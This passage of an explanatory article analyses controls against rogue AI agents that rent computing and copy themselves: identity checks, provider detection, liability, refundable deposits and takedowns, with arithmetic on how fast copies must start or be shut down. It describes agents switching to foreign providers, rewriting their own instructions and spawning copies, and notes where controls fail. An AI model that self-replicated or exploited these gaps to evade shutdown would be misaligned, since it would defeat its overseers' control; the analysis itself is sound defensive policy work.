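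Much of the cost of an identification program is the same for a small provider as for a large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that a manager would need about two weeks to design the program, and that each yearly update would take up to two more, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time. At $100 an hour, two weeks of work cost $8,000, while someone who rents out one graphics card for $1 an hour, 60% of the time, earns about $5,300 a year. The proposal's literal wording covers any American who offers such a service, which would include people who rent out their hardware on Akash. Resellers could adopt a larger provider's program by agreement, and a marketplace might be able to offer something similar to the hardware owners who use it.

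Strict rules in one country can also move business elsewhere. When India introduced its rules, several companies that sell virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address, removed their servers from the country and served Indian customers from abroad. Commenters on the American proposal predicted that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers if the government restricted their accounts. A rogue agent can switch more easily than most customers because it has no office or staff to relocate. But the rules can still help if the remaining sellers are few, expensive or unreliable, because an agent on a tight budget may not be able to afford to keep running at the higher price.

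### Making somebody responsible

Courts don't treat software as a legal person, so they look for a developer, deployer or operator to hold liable. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a 2025 Florida case in which a judge let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under such a rule, a person who releases an agent can't escape liability by giving up control of it.

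Wu considers it unresolved who is accountable when an anonymous developer's agent runs on decentralized infrastructure. Even if investigators identify the developer, they may struggle to prove which of the agent's later actions follow from its original design, especially if it has rewritten its own instructions and started copies of itself.

One response would be to give the agent a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's. A court could then fine it or issue orders against it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that people might use this status to let the agent take the blame for harm they intended. It therefore prefers a version in which the agent's assets can be seized and those who materially enable its deployment or benefit from it remain liable, particularly if they left out required safeguards. Seizure works only where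 an issuer or exchange can freeze the money, as with the stablecoins discussed earlier. Holding people who enable the agent liable could be more useful, because it would reach investors, marketplaces and hosts that have names and bank accounts. If this liability were too broad, though, it would also threaten hosts that had no way of knowing that their customer was an AI agent.

The paper also suggests economic friction for fully automated customers. Hosts could create it by requiring a refundable deposit, for example. With a launch cost of $100 and a daily takedown rate of 5%, as calculated earlier, each copy has to save more than $5 a day to keep the population from shrinking. If hosts also required a $500 deposit and kept it when they shut a customer down for abuse, each shutdown would cost the lineage $600, and each copy would have to save more than $30 a day. The copy in the earlier example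 saves only $10 a day. An honest customer would get the deposit back and lose only the interest on it, which is $25 a year at 5%.

Deposits also avoid much of the privacy problem, since the host doesn't have to know the customer's identity. But hosts would have an incentive to falsely report abuse to keep the money, so an independent party would have to settle disputes. Deposits also do nothing against an agent that steals its computing or goes unnoticed.

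### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it reaches | Speed | International cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at sign-up | New rentals from sellers under the law | Immediate at sign-up, but laws take years | High, because lax countries can take the business |
| Detection by providers | Agents that behave unusually on that provider's machines | Minutes to weeks | Little for one host, more for a whole lineage |
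| Sanctions on hosts | Hosts known for sheltering criminals | Months of investigation | High, since the hosts are mostly abroad |
| Network disconnection | Every customer of one host | Hours | Little if the carriers are willing |
| Coordinated takedown | Machines that investigators have identified | Days, after long preparation | High |
| Chip location checks | Newer data-center chips | Years, as new chips replace old ones | Moderate, since few companies design the chips |
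| Removal of models | New downloads from cooperating sites | Minutes | High, because copies spread to other sites |
| Liability and deposits | People a court can find, and customers of participating hosts | Years for a court case, immediate for a deposit | High for defendants abroad |

The fast controls work only after somebody notices the agent, and those that don't depend on noticing it take years to put in place. Combining the controls is more effective than the table suggests, because some reduce the rate at which new copies start while others raise the rate at which copies are shut down. In the earlier example, each copy has a 10% daily chance of starting another and a 5% chance of being shut down. The population would stop growing if identity checks halved the first rate, or if better detection doubled the second. With both, it would shrink by 5% a day and halve in two weeks, even if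 some sellers still didn't check identities and copies lasted ten days on average.
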